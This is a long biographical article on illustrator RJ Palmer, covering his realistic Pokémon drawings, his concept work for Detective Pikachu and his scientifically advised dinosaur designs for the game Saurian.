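# RJ Palmer: creature designer, Detective Pikachu concept artist and critic of AI image generators

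## Early training and the realistic Pokémon drawings

RJ Palmer is a concept artist and illustrator from California who posts his work online under the name arvalis. He became known in 2012 for drawing Pokémon, the cartoon creatures of the Japanese video games, as if they were real animals. The drawings led to a job on the Hollywood film *Detective Pikachu* (2019), and he has also drawn dinosaurs and worked on video games. In August 2022 he reached a different audience with his posts about Stable Diffusion, an AI system that makes pictures from written descriptions. The posts became an early focus of artists' objections to such systems.

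A concept artist designs how characters, creatures and places might look before a studio makes a film or a game. Colleagues debate the drawings, ask for changes and pass the designs they keep to the people who make the finished images. Palmer specialises in creature design, which means inventing animals and monsters with believable anatomy. LightBox Expo's *RJ Palmer*, the convention's short biography of him, gives his favourite animal as *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

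Pokémon began in 1996 as a pair of Nintendo games in which players catch, train and battle fictional creatures. There are now more than a thousand species, most with simple shapes and bright, flat colours. Many "evolve", which in the games means that a single creature changes within moments into a bigger, stronger form. Palmer's Pokémon drawings are fan art, which admirers make, usually without a licence, of characters someone else owns.

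### From dinosaurs to art school

Palmer started drawing at three, with dinosaurs and Godzilla. He moved on to dragons, then to fantasy and science fiction, he said in Lightspeed magazine's *Artist Showcase*, an interview from when he was a student at the Academy of Art University in San Francisco. For a while he planned to become a palaeontologist, but he gave that up when he realised that the job involved more than drawing dinosaurs, according to The Daily Dot's *This artist's realistic Pokémon drawings got him a job on 'Detective Pikachu'* (2018).

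In the Lightspeed interview, Palmer, then a student, said he wanted to be lead illustrator on a game like Final Fantasy, Assassin's Creed or Monster Hunter, a series in which players track and fight large beasts. He hoped to spend months designing creatures and developing their world. He and some friends from high school were already building a world in homage to Japanese role-playing games. His favourite artists included Kev Walker, Jason Chan and Wes Burt, along with the teams behind Prince of Persia and Monster Hunter. He did not include Pokémon in his list of existing properties he would most like to work on.

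He credited the school with teaching him anatomy, colour theory and a better understanding of light. One of his class projects already shows the way of thinking behind the later drawings. Assigned to design a character for one of the four elements, he chose air and drew a woman with a small mechanical bird on her finger. He said the design "clicked" once he gave her gills along the ribcage, through which she draws in ordinary air before breathing it out as a magic air that brings her machines to life. He looked for an organ that could do the magic, then designed the rest of the figure around it.

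By then he worked almost entirely on a computer, with an occasional sketch on paper. He settled the composition first, with one strong creature or character at its centre, then chose a palette and filled in the detail last.

### Two seasons

The realistic Pokémon series started by accident. Palmer told The Escapist that he had been doodling a "sharkasaurus" which turned into Garchomp, a finned, shark-like dragon from the games. People liked it, so he drew more, as he recalled in Pulse's *How Pokémon were transformed into lifelike creatures for 'Detective Pikachu'*, the transcript of a video interview. The look also owes something to Monster Hunter, an older enthusiasm of his. HyperX's *Meet the Detective Pikachu artist who got the job thanks to Pokemon*, a 2019 interview, describes the pictures as Pokémon in the style of that series.

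Palmer divides the series into two "seasons". He began the first in 2012 and spent only about a day on each drawing. The Daily Dot says this season lasted eight months, while Palmer counted 18 illustrations in about six months when he posted *Yveltal*, the picture that closed the second season in 2016, under the name arvalis. Both accounts say the second season took around three years. Many of its drawings needed 30 to 40 hours each, spread over a working week, and Palmer spent roughly another day beforehand researching the animals.

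Palmer, posting as arvalis, usually ended a caption with the hours he had spent on the drawing, and the totals grew over time. In the first season, *Dragonite* took 8 to 10 hours, *Charizard* 12 and *Blastoise* 15. Later, *Zapdos* (2016) took 33, *Typhlosion* about 40 and Yveltal 50. Tyrantrum, a red tyrannosaur and his favourite Pokémon, took more than 50. In its caption he called the amount of work "stupid" and pointed to all the scales and bones.

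Some accounts of the series don't make clear that the later drawings took longer than the early ones. The narrator in Pulse says Palmer spent 30 hours or more on every Pokémon he created, which is two or three times what he logged for the early favourites. The Escapist, writing when the series had 28 pictures, more accurately reported Palmer's figure as about 30 hours, especially for the more recent ones.

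Part of the extra time went into surface detail and part into secondary creatures. The early Dragonite picture covers one creature and its two younger forms. The caption for arvalis's *Gyarados*, a commission from the second season, describes a whole marine community, including a deep-sea living fossil and two species of eel-like fish that kill shellfish and lay their eggs in the empty shells.

### Turning biology into design

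Palmer usually kept a Pokémon's colours so that it stayed recognisable, and changed its shape to make it realistic. The harder job was finding a real animal, or several, that could explain how it looked and what it did.

Dragonite shows how he worked. In the games it is a stout orange dragon with small wings, and it begins life as Dratini, a limbless blue serpent. No snake grows into a four-limbed animal. Palmer had wanted to draw an amphibian Dragonite for weeks before his research gave him a good basis for it, when he noticed that Dratini looked "suspiciously like a salamander tadpole". A salamander larva is long and finned, and it develops into something that resembles a lizard. He wrote in the *Dragonite* caption that this was pretty much the only case in nature of a vaguely snake-like creature turning into a reptilian-looking one. The Daily Dot calls the result more frog than dragon,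 but Palmer's argument rests on the salamander. New Normative's *From Fan Art to Film Crew*, based on a conversation with Palmer at the convention Anime Expo, comes closer with the axolotl, a salamander that keeps its larval gills for life.

Palmer applied the same reasoning to Pokémon evolution. Biologists use "evolution" for change in a population over generations, but throughout the franchise an individual Pokémon evolves more or less at once. Palmer treated this change as growth. His Dragonite needs about 55 years to mature in the wild. His Magikarp, a feeble carp in the games, is the young of the enormous Gyarados, and naturalists in his invented world long failed to connect the two. He gave small wing nubs to the two younger forms of Charizard, a winged, fire-breathing dragon, so that the adult's wings would not appear suddenly.

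Blastoise is a giant turtle with two water cannons sticking out of its shell. No real turtle has anything like them, so Palmer looked into animals that use projectiles and settled on the squid, which moves by taking in water and forcing it out through a tube that it can aim. His Blastoise swallows water, stores it in an organ in its chest beneath the shell, and fires it through the cannons to push itself along. According to his caption, it feeds on shellfish, and in the picture it also fires water at a Shellder, a clam-like Pokémon, to help pull it off its rock.

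By the second season these explanations had become longer and more mechanical. Typhlosion has a mane of flame in the games. Palmer's version raids the hives of a bee-like Pokémon and eats the wax, which reacts in its mouth and makes its saliva flammable. It licks the saliva over a mantle of fire-resistant quills and grinds its "flint teeth" to strike a spark. The fire makes the bees less likely to attack while its head is inside their hive. The explanation wouldn't convince a zoologist, but each step gives the artist something to draw: a long tongue, odd teeth, and quills instead of fur.

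Other Pokémon had no single animal model, so Palmer combined several. In Pulse, he listed kangaroo, hairless cat, barn owl and a little rhinoceros as his sources for Mewtwo, a psychic creature that scientists in the games produce by cloning. The Daily Dot describes both Mewtwo and its ancestor Mew as foetus-like, with umbilical-cord tails that end in a kind of placental brain. That idea draws on Mewtwo's laboratory origin as much as on any animal.

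Biology narrowed Palmer's choices, but his taste also shaped the designs. Bulbasaur is a squat green quadruped with a bulb on its back, and many fans see it as a frog. Palmer rejected that reading because he liked Bulbasaur and did not care for frogs, he wrote in arvalis's *Bulbasaur*, and because the name contains "saur", which he took to mean lizard. He crossed a horned lizard with *Scutosaurus*, an armoured reptile that died out before the dinosaurs appeared, and partnered it with a plant whose flower stinks of death, which keeps large predators away and attracts insects for the young to eat. A commenter beneath the picture objected that "saur" means reptile and that the creature comes from horned frogs. Either animal could have been a biologically plausible basis for the design.

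Voltorb was perhaps the least promising subject, a sphere with eyes that looks exactly like a Poké Ball, the red and white device in which trainers keep their Pokémon. The Daily Dot identifies Palmer's version as a balled-up armadillo, while Game Informer (2016) describes it as looking almost like a lizard. In his caption for *Zapdos*, where Voltorb also appears, Palmer named no model animal and explained the resemblance to a Poké Ball as mimicry. In his account, wild Pokémon have learned to fear the balls that trainers discard across the countryside, so an animal that can roll up and pass for one is safer from predators. He added that conservationists and professors in the Pokémon world disagree about what this proves.

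### Tools and captions

Palmer used ordinary equipment. He drew in the image editor Photoshop with a Wacom tablet, which sends pen strokes to the computer, and kept his reference pictures on a second monitor. As a student, he had recommended saving Photoshop brushes as presets because opening a long brush menu slowed the program down.

Much of the drawings' appeal lay in their captions, which Palmer wrote as a field guide from inside the Pokémon world. He called them "flavor text", a gamer's term for descriptive writing that has no effect on the rules, and joked under his Yveltal drawing that they were the real reason his readers came. He often gave a creature's legend a natural explanation. In the games, Yveltal is a bird that drains the life from everything around it, but in the caption it is a giant carnivore that gorges before hibernating, leaving the region quiet. In arvalis's *Giratina*,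 the ghostly dragon from another dimension becomes an immense arthropod, the group that includes insects and crabs. Its larva floats through deep caverns full of heavy gas, and its legs thicken as it climbs towards the surface.

The Daily Dot misreports one such explanation. In Palmer's *Eevee*, a small fox-like Pokémon takes one of several adult forms depending on where it lives. The Daily Dot says a lightning strike produces the electric form, Jolteon, but Palmer wrote that repeated exposure to weak currents does, and that scientists in his world dismiss the lightning story as legend.

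He also liked to interrupt the serious tone with jokes. After three solemn paragraphs on electric Pokémon, the *Zapdos* caption ends with "Magnemites are hovercrabs." The Bayleef entry in arvalis's *Meganium* reads "Bayleef is a Pokemon," while the rest of the text describes a forest where an introduced species is driving out a native fungus-eater.

### An audience, and an argument for fan art

Palmer's drawings found an audience on his Tumblr blog and on DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work and comment on each other's. On DeviantArt, the Eevee picture has 5.1 million views and Charizard has 3.6 million. Yveltal took 50 hours, four times as long as Charizard, but has only about half a million views. The comparison is rough, because older pictures have had longer to collect views and Charizard is one of the most popular Pokémon. Still, there is no sign that the drawings he spent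 longer on attracted more views.

Blogs and games sites spread the pictures. Page, in *Realistic Pokemon Video Game Character Illustrations by R.J. Palmer*, linked to both of his pages for readers of the blog Laughing Squid. In October 2013 Game Informer's *Artist Imagines What Realistic Pokémon Might Look Like* included details of where to buy a printed book of the drawings and listed his plans for more, including Tyrantrum. The magazine later covered the series almost picture by picture. When the second season ended, Game Informer's *Realistic Pokémon Artist Puts All His Recent Work Into Giant Impressive Collage* announced a montage of more than 100 species and a second book. Palmer continued to draw realistic Pokémon after working on the film. Game Informer's *Detective Pikachu Film Concept Artist Shares Realistic Take On Vaporeon And Ninetales* (2019) shows two Pokémon of opposed types,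 water and fire, at peace because they grew up together in captivity.

By then Palmer was making money from the hobby by selling prints and books. Private clients also commissioned several of the pictures, including Eevee, most of which he painted on a live video stream. His captions credit the characters to Nintendo. He posted *Zapdos* under a Creative Commons licence that lets others share the picture if they name him, but not sell it or alter it.

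Palmer has drawn on his own experience to argue against some art teachers' view that fan art is a waste of effort. He told The Daily Dot that because the character already exists, the artist does not have to design everything from scratch and is free to experiment and tell a story. He also argued that fan art shows employers an applicant can get excited about somebody else's idea, which matters because concept artists spend much of their working lives on other people's properties. "Don't let anybody tell you that fanart doesn't get you anywhere," he said. He told HyperX that artists should draw whatever they are passionate about because viewers can tell when they are faking interest, though he allowed that a very obscure passion might not win much of a following.

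Palmer's claim that fan art can lead to paid work is supported by his own career. According to Kotaku's *"Realistic Pokémon" Artist Got A Job On The Detective Pikachu Movie*, the film's production designer searched the web for "realistic Pokemon" and found Kotaku's old posts about Palmer's drawings of 2012 and 2013. *RJ Palmer for Detective Pikachu*, published by his old school, Academy of Art University, goes further and cites his story as evidence that the odds of being hired for a major project by putting work online are pretty good. One success is weak evidence of the odds, and a school has reasons to advertise its graduates. Palmer also had advantages that a beginner with a DeviantArt page may lack, including formal training in anatomy and a subject with millions of devoted fans.

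## Designing Pokémon for Detective Pikachu

*Detective Pikachu* is a live-action film about a young man who searches for his missing father in a city where people and Pokémon live side by side. His partner is a talking Pikachu, a yellow, mouse-like creature that is the best-known Pokémon. Legendary Pictures, the studio behind the film, had to put dozens of cartoon animals next to human actors, and Palmer had already spent four years working on much the same problem for fun.

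### A job by Monday

Nigel Phelps, the film's production designer, was in charge of its overall look and of hiring and leading the art department. After finding the fan art through a web search, he emailed Palmer, saying he worked for Legendary and would like to talk to him about something. Palmer guessed it was a Godzilla sequel. On the phone, Phelps told him it was Pokémon and asked whether he wanted to come to work on Monday. The call came on a Tuesday, and Palmer was in San Francisco while the job was in Los Angeles. He told HyperX that he packed everything into his car and went, worrying that the whole thing was a prank.

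Palmer worked on the film for about seven months in 2016 and 2017, according to Kotaku. He told The Daily Dot that he was one of the first artists on the project and that Legendary hired him before it had a director. Rob Letterman officially became director at the end of November 2016, so Palmer had left by the middle of 2017 unless his months there were broken up. He drew Pikachu while the script was still changing and before the character had a voice actor. Ryan Reynolds joined the cast a month before filming started in January 2018.

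### The person to ask about Pokémon

Detective Pikachu was Palmer's first film job, and he recalled his title as something like concept artist and junior illustrator. He was the youngest of the eight or nine people in the art department at the time, and the only Pokémon fan. He designed creatures and environments and painted key art, which he described to New Normative as pictures of what scenes in the film might look like.

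Colleagues also asked him which Pokémon was which. One of them painted an environment with Charizard in the background and left off its tail flame. Palmer suggested adding it, and the artist was surprised to learn that the flame is always there. Palmer came to think that such gaps were normal in Hollywood. He told HyperX that most people working on a property there seemed never to have encountered it before, and repeated an acquaintance's story that nobody on a Ninja Turtles film had read or watched the original.

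Knowledge of Pokémon was also uneven at the effects studios. Framestore was one of the companies that turned the designs into computer-generated animals. Its creative director of film, Jonathan Fawkner, recalled in VFX Voice's *VFX Helps Pokémon Go Live in Hollywood* (2019) that he ran ideas past the studio's millennials because they knew far more about Pokémon than he or the director did.

### Notes from Tokyo

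Palmer told Pulse that the design work was a constant back and forth. He would draw a creature, hear people's opinions, redraw it, and hear more opinions. A change that pleased one person would displease another, and the artists had to look for a middle ground.

The Pokémon Company, which manages the franchise from Japan, wanted to see everything the art department made and to give notes on it. Palmer thought this was great, and wished that Sega had kept similar control over the film of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, whose first trailer had just appalled fans. Producer Cale Boyter told Hilliard (2019), in *Pokémon Goes Hollywood*, that the film-makers held three-hour video conferences with Tokyo several times a week, and had been talking to the company for more than a year.

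The company's officials judged designs against the "original setting", their term for a Pokémon's exact look in the games and the animated series. Erik Nordby, the film's visual effects supervisor, gave Busch examples in *'Completely horrifying'*. The officials kept asking for eyes closer to the originals, but eyeballs that big would have collided inside the skull. The creatures also had no eyelids, and Letterman insisted that they be able to blink. The officials also explained that what look like a belt and underwear on Machamp, a muscular fighter, are actually its skin.

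Nordby told TIME that the company wanted Pikachu's coat to be short and glossy like a horse's, so that it barely looked like fur, while his team thought a hard yellow surface would be disturbing. When the artists added grit to make a creature look real, the company thought it looked dirty.

Accounts differ on how firmly the company could say no. When Hilliard asked Boyter whether it had flatly refused anything, he replied that they were "really not like that". Nordby told Busch that when he and Letterman showed executives an early Lickitung, a pink creature with an enormous tongue, they said it would not be in the film under any circumstances. Lickitung did appear, in a simpler design and a much smaller part. Nordby's account is more convincing because he names the creature and says what happened to it, while Boyter was speaking about a business partner during the shoot. Few of Nordby's stories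 have dates, and some probably come from after Palmer's time on the film, but they explain why Palmer's drawings moved steadily towards the cartoon.

### Shape and colour

Palmer told HyperX that a character's shapes and colours make it readable, and that an artist redrawing a familiar character in a more realistic style can change one a good deal as long as the other stays. His own series relied on colour, because he finds shapes more fun to play with.

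For his fan art of Pikachu, for example, Palmer worked from rodents and lagomorphs, the group that includes rabbits. A Pikachu drawn this way loses the cartoon's round head and stubby body but is still recognizable by its bright yellow coat and red cheeks. The film instead kept the cartoon's shapes and covered them in realistic fur.

The film's Pikachu is weaker evidence for the rule than he seems, though, because he kept his colours too. The changes were mostly to his surface. Pete Dionne supervised the work at MPC, the lead effects studio for the character. In Gizmodo's *How Detective Pikachu Built Its Adorable Star*, he said his team decided at the start never to change the silhouette, and then looked for an animal that could physically exist inside it. They fitted a skeleton and muscles into the outline and adjusted the proportions. Dionne thought the skeleton came from a bush baby or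 a lemur, but in an interview with The Art of VFX, *POKÉMON DETECTIVE PIKACHU*, he compared it to a rabbit's.

Dionne would probably reject the half of the rule that Palmer relied on in his fan art. In his experience, even the slightest departure from the television design stopped Pikachu looking like Pikachu, whatever colour he was. The two men were solving different problems, because someone looking at Palmer's drawing sees a still picture, usually with the creature's name attached, and can enjoy working out the resemblance, while the film had to keep Pikachu recognisable in more than a thousand shots, including many in which he talks.

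Expression mattered as much as shape or colour. When the animators moved Pikachu's face like a human one, he no longer looked like himself, even though his design hadn't changed. They gave him a cat's facial muscles, recorded about 80 of Reynolds's expressions, and matched them to the cartoon Pikachu's six or seven.

Recognising a character also doesn't mean liking it. Ravi Bansal, the art director for the film's creatures, told TIME that the team began with rodents and rabbits, much as Palmer had, and found that making Pikachu more rabbit-like made it less appealing. Palmer's rule doesn't address appeal, which a $150 million family film needed most. He seems to have agreed about the result. He told HyperX that the finished design was about as good as it could be for a Pikachu with cartoon shapes, and he particularly admired the fur when it got dirty and wet.

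### Designs that the film left behind

The four Charizards Palmer later posted online are the clearest record of how his work changed. He captioned one as the first thing he did on the film, and "a lot more naturalistic" than where the production ended up. He drew another while the artists were tracing over the art of Ken Sugimori, the original Pokémon illustrator, to stay closer to his proportions. The third, which he never finished, was his own idea of how to bring the dragon into the real world. In the last he tried to make a flat drawing look like the digital sculptures some concept artists produce, and he was very proud of it. New Normative sets one of his Charizards beside official artwork and points out that the silhouettes match.

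Charizard changed further at the effects stage. According to Nordby in Pulse Uganda's *Pokémon Reimagined for 3-D*, the team doubled the size of the original character's wings, which were too small for flight, and added crocodile-like scales to make him more threatening. Palmer had also borrowed from crocodilians for his fan-art Charizard, but the similarity may be coincidental, since crocodiles are an obvious model for a menacing reptile's skin.

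Venusaur, the adult form of Bulbasaur, changed more between Palmer's early design and the film. Nintendo Life called his version "a real monster" and the film's much cuter. Some readers commented that they preferred Palmer's, and some expected it to give children nightmares.

For Pikachu, Palmer wanted bald cheeks that would conduct electricity. As in his fan art, he used a body part to explain an odd power. When he posted the drawings in May 2019, he admitted in a tweet, which Kotaku Australia reproduced, that the idea would not have worked nearly as well as the final design. Some of these early Pikachus scowl and laugh like Danny DeVito, the short, gravelly-voiced actor many fans wanted for the part. Palmer wrote that he had "definitely tried pushing" that angle.

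The film-makers told Hilliard that they had thought about DeVito and had animated an early Pikachu to lines from his old roles, as they did with several other actors. Their account is better evidence that DeVito was courted for the role than Palmer's drawings, which Peters took as a sign of it in a report for ComicBook.com. The drawings were part of Palmer's private campaign, and neither he nor the film-makers connected them with the tests.

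His most personal contribution was a museum, which he badly wanted in the film so that he could paint fossil Pokémon, as he explained under the name arvalis in *Detective Pikachu-Museum*. In the scene he illustrated, a guide frightens children with a live Tyrantrum that is really a Ditto, a blob that can copy any other creature. He filled the rooms with statues of godlike Pokémon and with friezes showing a creation myth and the ancient war from *Pokémon X* and *Y*. Close-ups in NintendoSoup's *Detective Pikachu Artist Shares Concept Art From Scrapped Museum Scene* include a Tyrantrum skeleton and the fossils of two extinct shellfish-like species.

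The scene was cut, along with Tyrantrum. Palmer warned HyperX against treating this as a scoop, since the team had discussed basically every Pokémon at some point and only Pikachu was certain to appear. The finished film does have a Ditto disguised as a villain's human bodyguard. New Normative noted the similarity, but nobody involved has said that one led to the other. New Normative also shows an early version of a scene in which Charizard and Gyarados confront each other more than they do in the film.

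### Who designed the film's Pokémon

Palmer told HyperX that none of the final designs is exactly his, though he feels he can see some of the "DNA" of what he was working on. He called himself one small cog and said he had no hand in the effects studios' work.

Those studios did a great deal of design work as well as building the creatures. Fawkner told VFX Voice that the art departments at Framestore and MPC spent about a year on the characters. They worked out each character's look, tested its movement, and then produced a fully rendered, rotating model for inspection. The Pokémon Company had to approve every stage. Dionne said that MPC designed about 40 of the creatures and had more than 600 people on the film. Framestore's *Pokémon Detective Pikachu* gives that studio's share as 24, including Charizard. Image Engine, a third studio, built Eevee and its fiery adult form, Flareon, from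 start to finish, according to its *Pokémon Detective Pikachu*. These figures come from companies advertising their work, but they roughly match the usual count of 60 to 65 Pokémon for the whole film.

Dionne told The Art of VFX that most of the creatures began as concept art, which Letterman, Nordby, Legendary and The Pokémon Company revised until they were satisfied. The modellers then took over. Pikachu was the exception. His look depended so much on how he moved and behaved that MPC developed him as a digital puppet from the start, so his design is the least likely in the film to have come from a single drawing by Palmer or anyone else.

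IMDb lists Palmer in the art department as "concept artist / illustrator", without the "uncredited" label it gives some of his colleagues. More than a dozen other people have concept-art credits, far more than the small team he remembered, because the list covers the whole production. Ken Barthelmey has the creature designer credit.

Palmer's fan art got him hired, and his drawings were part of the early search for a style, but there is no good evidence that any particular creature on screen came from him. Some accounts give him more credit. The fan database Pocketmonsters states that his fan art inspired the film's realistic designs, and The Daily Dot suggested that the film might have looked entirely different without it. The finished creatures have believable bones and skin, as his do, but effects artists routinely build animals that way, and Letterman had his own reasons for wanting realism.

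Palmer first saw the final designs in the November 2018 trailer, when he was working for the games company Ubisoft. He told The Daily Dot that they looked more realistic than he had expected from his time on the project, which suggests that much of the realism was added after he left.

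## Dinosaurs, games and other creature work

Palmer was already designing dinosaurs for *Saurian*, an independent video game, when Legendary phoned him about Pokémon. The player is a newly hatched dinosaur that has to eat, drink and avoid predators long enough to grow up. Palmer told the games site Cliqist that *Saurian* is the only project he has approached for work, and that other jobs usually come to him. He described it as "basically like a masterclass on drawing dinosaurs properly."

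The game is set in Hell Creek, a landscape that palaeontologists know from rocks in the northern United States. *Tyrannosaurus* and *Triceratops* lived there just before the mass extinction 66 million years ago. The developer, Urvogel Games, asked the public for $55,000 in 2016 and raised more than $220,000. TCB's *Kickstarting Innovation*, an interview with project leader Nick Turinetti, describes a team of 14 that studied an emu named Gerry as a model for its dinosaurs. Urvogel put an unfinished version on sale in August 2017 and has yet to release the full game.

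### Working from the science

Paleoart means pictures of extinct animals based on scientific evidence. In *Episode 65* of the podcast Palaeocast, Marshall (2016) asked Turinetti whether a video game could count as paleoart too. The team used similar methods, building its models from scientific papers and then asking palaeontologists to check how the animals looked and moved.

Palmer sometimes began designing an animal before the research on it was published. *Dakotaraptor* was a large feathered predator from Hell Creek that palaeontologists named in 2015. When he posted *Saurian-Dakotaraptor* as arvalis, Palmer warned that he had taken the animal's size and proportions from an earlier draft of the paper and that they might change. He made a featherless version so that he could try different arrangements of feathers over it. The design took him a day and a half and, by his account, many discarded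 concepts. He was delighted with the animal, which was the right size to compare with the raptors of *Jurassic Park*, and nicknamed it "the Dragon Slayer".

Michael Habib, a palaeontologist who specialises in biomechanics, gave the team rough estimates of how fast its dinosaurs could run and how high they could jump. He told Cliqist that he could do this for an animal of any size because the basic mathematics is the same. An animal that leaves the ground with upward speed *v* raises its centre of mass by *v*²/2*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so a take-off at five metres per second gives a rise of about 1.3 metres. Take-off speed is hard to estimate from a fossil because it depends on leg muscles that have rotted away.

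Palmer mentioned the raptors' jumps as an example of what he had learned from the experts. Estimates like these affect a game's animation more than a still drawing. Habib also reviewed the walk and trot of one of the armoured dinosaurs. *Saurian* was Habib's first game, although he typically consults on one to three television programmes a year.

### Rebuilding *Tyrannosaurus*

The palaeontologists had their greatest influence on *Tyrannosaurus rex*, Palmer's favourite animal. *Saurian*'s first version had feathers, but the team gave it a scaly tail because of rumours about unpublished skin impressions. In 2017, the palaeontologist Phil Bell and his colleagues described fossil skin from several parts of the body, all covered in tiny scales. Close relatives had similar skin on other parts. Mark Witton, one of the game's scientific consultants, alerted the team, which began a redesign that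 August and finished it about a year later.

The team explained its reasoning in a 2018 blog post, which the Korean blogger webohi republished, mostly in translation, in *티라노사우루스 사우리안 디자인 Saurian Tyrannosaurus Design* (2022). Critics of the all-scaly *Tyrannosaurus* had argued that feathers might have failed to fossilise, or might have grown only where no skin survives. The team replied that similar rocks had preserved extensive feathers on ostrich-like dinosaurs, and that when every known patch of skin shows the same scales, the simplest conclusion is that scales covered the whole animal. It also cited work on body heat by Scott Hartman, an expert on dinosaur anatomy who advised on the redesign. Large bodies lose heat slowly, so animals stop benefiting from insulation at between one and three tonnes, depending on the air temperature, and an adult *Tyrannosaurus* weighed several times that.

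These are good reasons to draw scales, but they don't rule out a few feathers. Hartman summarised the new research as suggesting that the largest tyrannosaurs had either no feathers or "minimal coverings".

The heat argument also doesn't apply to hatchlings, which were small enough to need insulation, so Palmer's scaly hatchlings are more of a guess than his scaly adult. In his caption to *Saurian T. rex Life stages*, Palmer, posting as arvalis, reported the experts' advice that animals cannot completely change their body covering as they age. He added that young cassowaries are not an exception, because the skin under the head feathers they lose is bare all along, not scaly. The team was less categorical in its own post. It allowed that a young *Tyrannosaurus* could have shed feathers as it grew, but knew of no living or extinct animal that had done so.

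Skin was the last stage of the redesign. Palmer based the head on a print he owned, made from a scan of the skull of Stan, a well-known *Tyrannosaurus* specimen, because that skull was the least damaged. He had to correct the position of the teeth. The gastralia, a basket of thin bones in the belly, were harder because museums often leave them out of mounted skeletons. Hartman helped him find a photograph of a set still in the rock.

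Palmer then spent months working out the muscles from scientific papers and watched a dozen videos of alligator dissections. Crocodilians and birds are the closest living relatives of the extinct dinosaurs, so anatomists study both to infer the muscles that fossils do not preserve. He drew every muscle on its own layer in Photoshop and revised them under Hartman's guidance. The illustration took him 320 hours, more than he had spent on anything before and over six times as long as the Pokémon that had taken him longest to draw.

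Experts disagreed about parts of the face, so the team had to choose between their views. A 2017 study of *Daspletosaurus*, a close relative, had argued from the texture of its skull that it had large, flat scales on the sides of its face, like a crocodile's. The team objected that crocodiles have no such scales, because the pattern on their heads comes from hard skin that cracks as they grow. Witton and a fellow palaeontologist, Dave Hone, thought the ridges and pits in a tyrannosaur's upper jaw looked more like the bone beneath the big ornamental scales of some lizards, and Palmer's animal has scales of that kind.

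The *Tyrannosaurus* also has lips. The team relied on research by Ashley Morhardt, who compared the number of small holes for nerves and blood vessels in an animal's jawbones with the tissue around its mouth. Animals with more than 100 holes tend to have exposed teeth, as crocodiles do. *Tyrannosaurus* has between 50 and 100, which suggests immobile, lizard-like lips that covered the teeth when the mouth was shut.

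Palmer could still make some choices by taste. He liked thick forearms, and the team adjusted them after Hartman asked for changes. The horny plates on the back of the neck were a purely aesthetic choice, although the team pointed out that some birds with heavily armoured heads have similar growths there. Palmer had to start with the bones for this design and could follow his preferences only on details they didn't settle, whereas in the realistic Pokémon series he could model a creature on any animal he liked and build an explanation around it.

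Palmer called the result the most accurate and rigorous *Tyrannosaurus* illustration he knew of. Hartman said it was the most exhaustive attempt to restore an extinct animal that he had worked on. Witton praised the proportions and muscles but was wary of calling anything in paleoart definitive, especially for an animal whose soft tissue is known only from scraps. Both men had advised on the project, so neither was neutral. Witton's caution still seems right, because the team had just replaced its own earlier *Tyrannosaurus* in response to newly published research.

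Another artist, Jacob Baardse, sculpted and textured a *Tyrannosaurus* for the game. Drawings informed the game's 3D models, which were also used to make new artwork. For the title screen, Palmer combined the models with his concept art and painted over them, as arvalis explained in *Saurian*.

### Choosing colours

Colour is harder to recover than anatomy. Palmer told Cliqist that scientists can sometimes work it out from the shapes of "little fossilized cells". These are actually melanosomes, the tiny structures inside cells that make the pigment melanin. Long, thin ones usually indicate black and round ones reddish brown, so scientists can infer part of a well-preserved feather's original colouring. Such fossils are rare, and without one the team normally borrowed colours from a dinosaur's relatives.

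The team studied large crocodiles and Komodo dragons for its *Tyrannosaurus*, because small, bright birds and lizards seemed poor models for such a huge animal. It aimed for a natural pattern that would not be too dull. Palmer based the colours of the young on baby Komodo dragons and on the chicks of ratites, the group of flightless birds that includes ostriches and emus. In both, the young are coloured differently from the adults, which helps the young to hide.

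Ratites are living dinosaurs, but Komodo dragons are only distant relatives of dinosaurs. Palmer chose them because a small, vulnerable animal that grows into a giant predator has good reason to hide when young. That makes camouflage plausible for a baby *Tyrannosaurus*, though it doesn't show which colours the animal had.

### A raptor that was wrong on purpose

Palmer also worked on *The Isle*, another dinosaur game, whose developers cared less about accuracy. He drew a deliberately inaccurate raptor for its promotional art and said that doing so was great fun. He told Cliqist that he started with real raptor anatomy, replaced the feathers with scales, and added features from monitor lizards, which include the Komodo dragon. He wanted a new twist on the look of *Jurassic Park*.

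For the two games, Palmer drew a scaly *Tyrannosaurus* that matches the fossil evidence and a scaly raptor that deliberately contradicts it. The raptor still has a believable skeleton, as his Pokémon do, because he changed the skin and left most of the anatomy alone. He prefers to draw dinosaurs according to the latest research, and he said that working with palaeontologists helped him towards his goal of becoming an accurate dinosaur artist.

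He has also paid to make that research easier for other artists to use. In *Komodo Dragon Muscle Study*, the artist sketchy-raptor writes that scientists have described lizard anatomy well, but often in publications that artists don't know about or can't get. Palmer had spent months extracting information about dinosaur muscles from technical papers and knew how useful a better reference could be, so he commissioned a digital model. It combines a real Komodo dragon's skeleton, taken from a CT scan, with sculpted muscles that represent monitors and other lizards in general.

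### Clients

Palmer's first professional job came from Fantasy Flight Games, a publisher of board and card games. In *RJ Palmer*, an interview posted by Animation Insider in December 2016, he credited Allison Theus with getting him the contract. He probably gave his answers several years earlier, since he says he is still attending art school "to some extent" and doesn't mention *Detective Pikachu*.

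When Palmer discovered DeviantArt at 15, he realized he was not as good as he had thought, and he had worked hard to improve ever since. By the time of the interview, he had attended workshops in San Francisco two years in a row, where three of his idols, including Jason Chan and Wes Burt, reviewed his portfolio. He advised beginners to show their work to anyone, be sociable online and always carry a business card or a portfolio on their phone.

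By November 2018 he was working for Ubisoft, which makes *Assassin's Creed*, one of the series he had hoped to illustrate when he was a student. He may not have worked on that series, since a large games company develops many projects at once and cancels some of them.

This Is Cool's *The Alien, Dinosaur and Creature Creations of RJ Palmer* also lists among his clients Sideshow Collectibles, which makes figures and statues, and the book publishers Disney Publishing and Scholastic. The list gives no titles or dates, so it is weaker evidence than a credit on a finished product. Palmer told Animation Insider that the worst thing about his job was waiting so long to show anyone his work, and that he could not yet talk about his favourite projects.

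### Pins, cards and books

Palmer can show and sell his independent work as soon as he finishes it. He has had a table at LightBox Expo in Pasadena and another in the Artist Alley at Anime Expo, where artists sell directly to visitors. There he sold enamel pins he called "Pokemonster Hunter", which New Normative describes as Pokémon in the style of Monster Hunter's emblems. He also made trading cards of Monster Hunter's beasts drawn as Pokémon.

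Palmer described the pins as "little abstractions", and they have almost nothing in common with his realistic drawings. A pin has to be recognisable at a glance and has no room for quills, bones or notes on natural history.

He also sells the pins through his online store. His two books of realistic Pokémon cost $24.99 and $29.99 when Lada reported on a new addition to the series in *Detective Pikachu Artist Returns to Realistic Pokemon With Grimmsnarl*. He offered the Photoshop file of his *Tyrannosaurus*, with its separate layers of muscle, on the online marketplace Gumroad.

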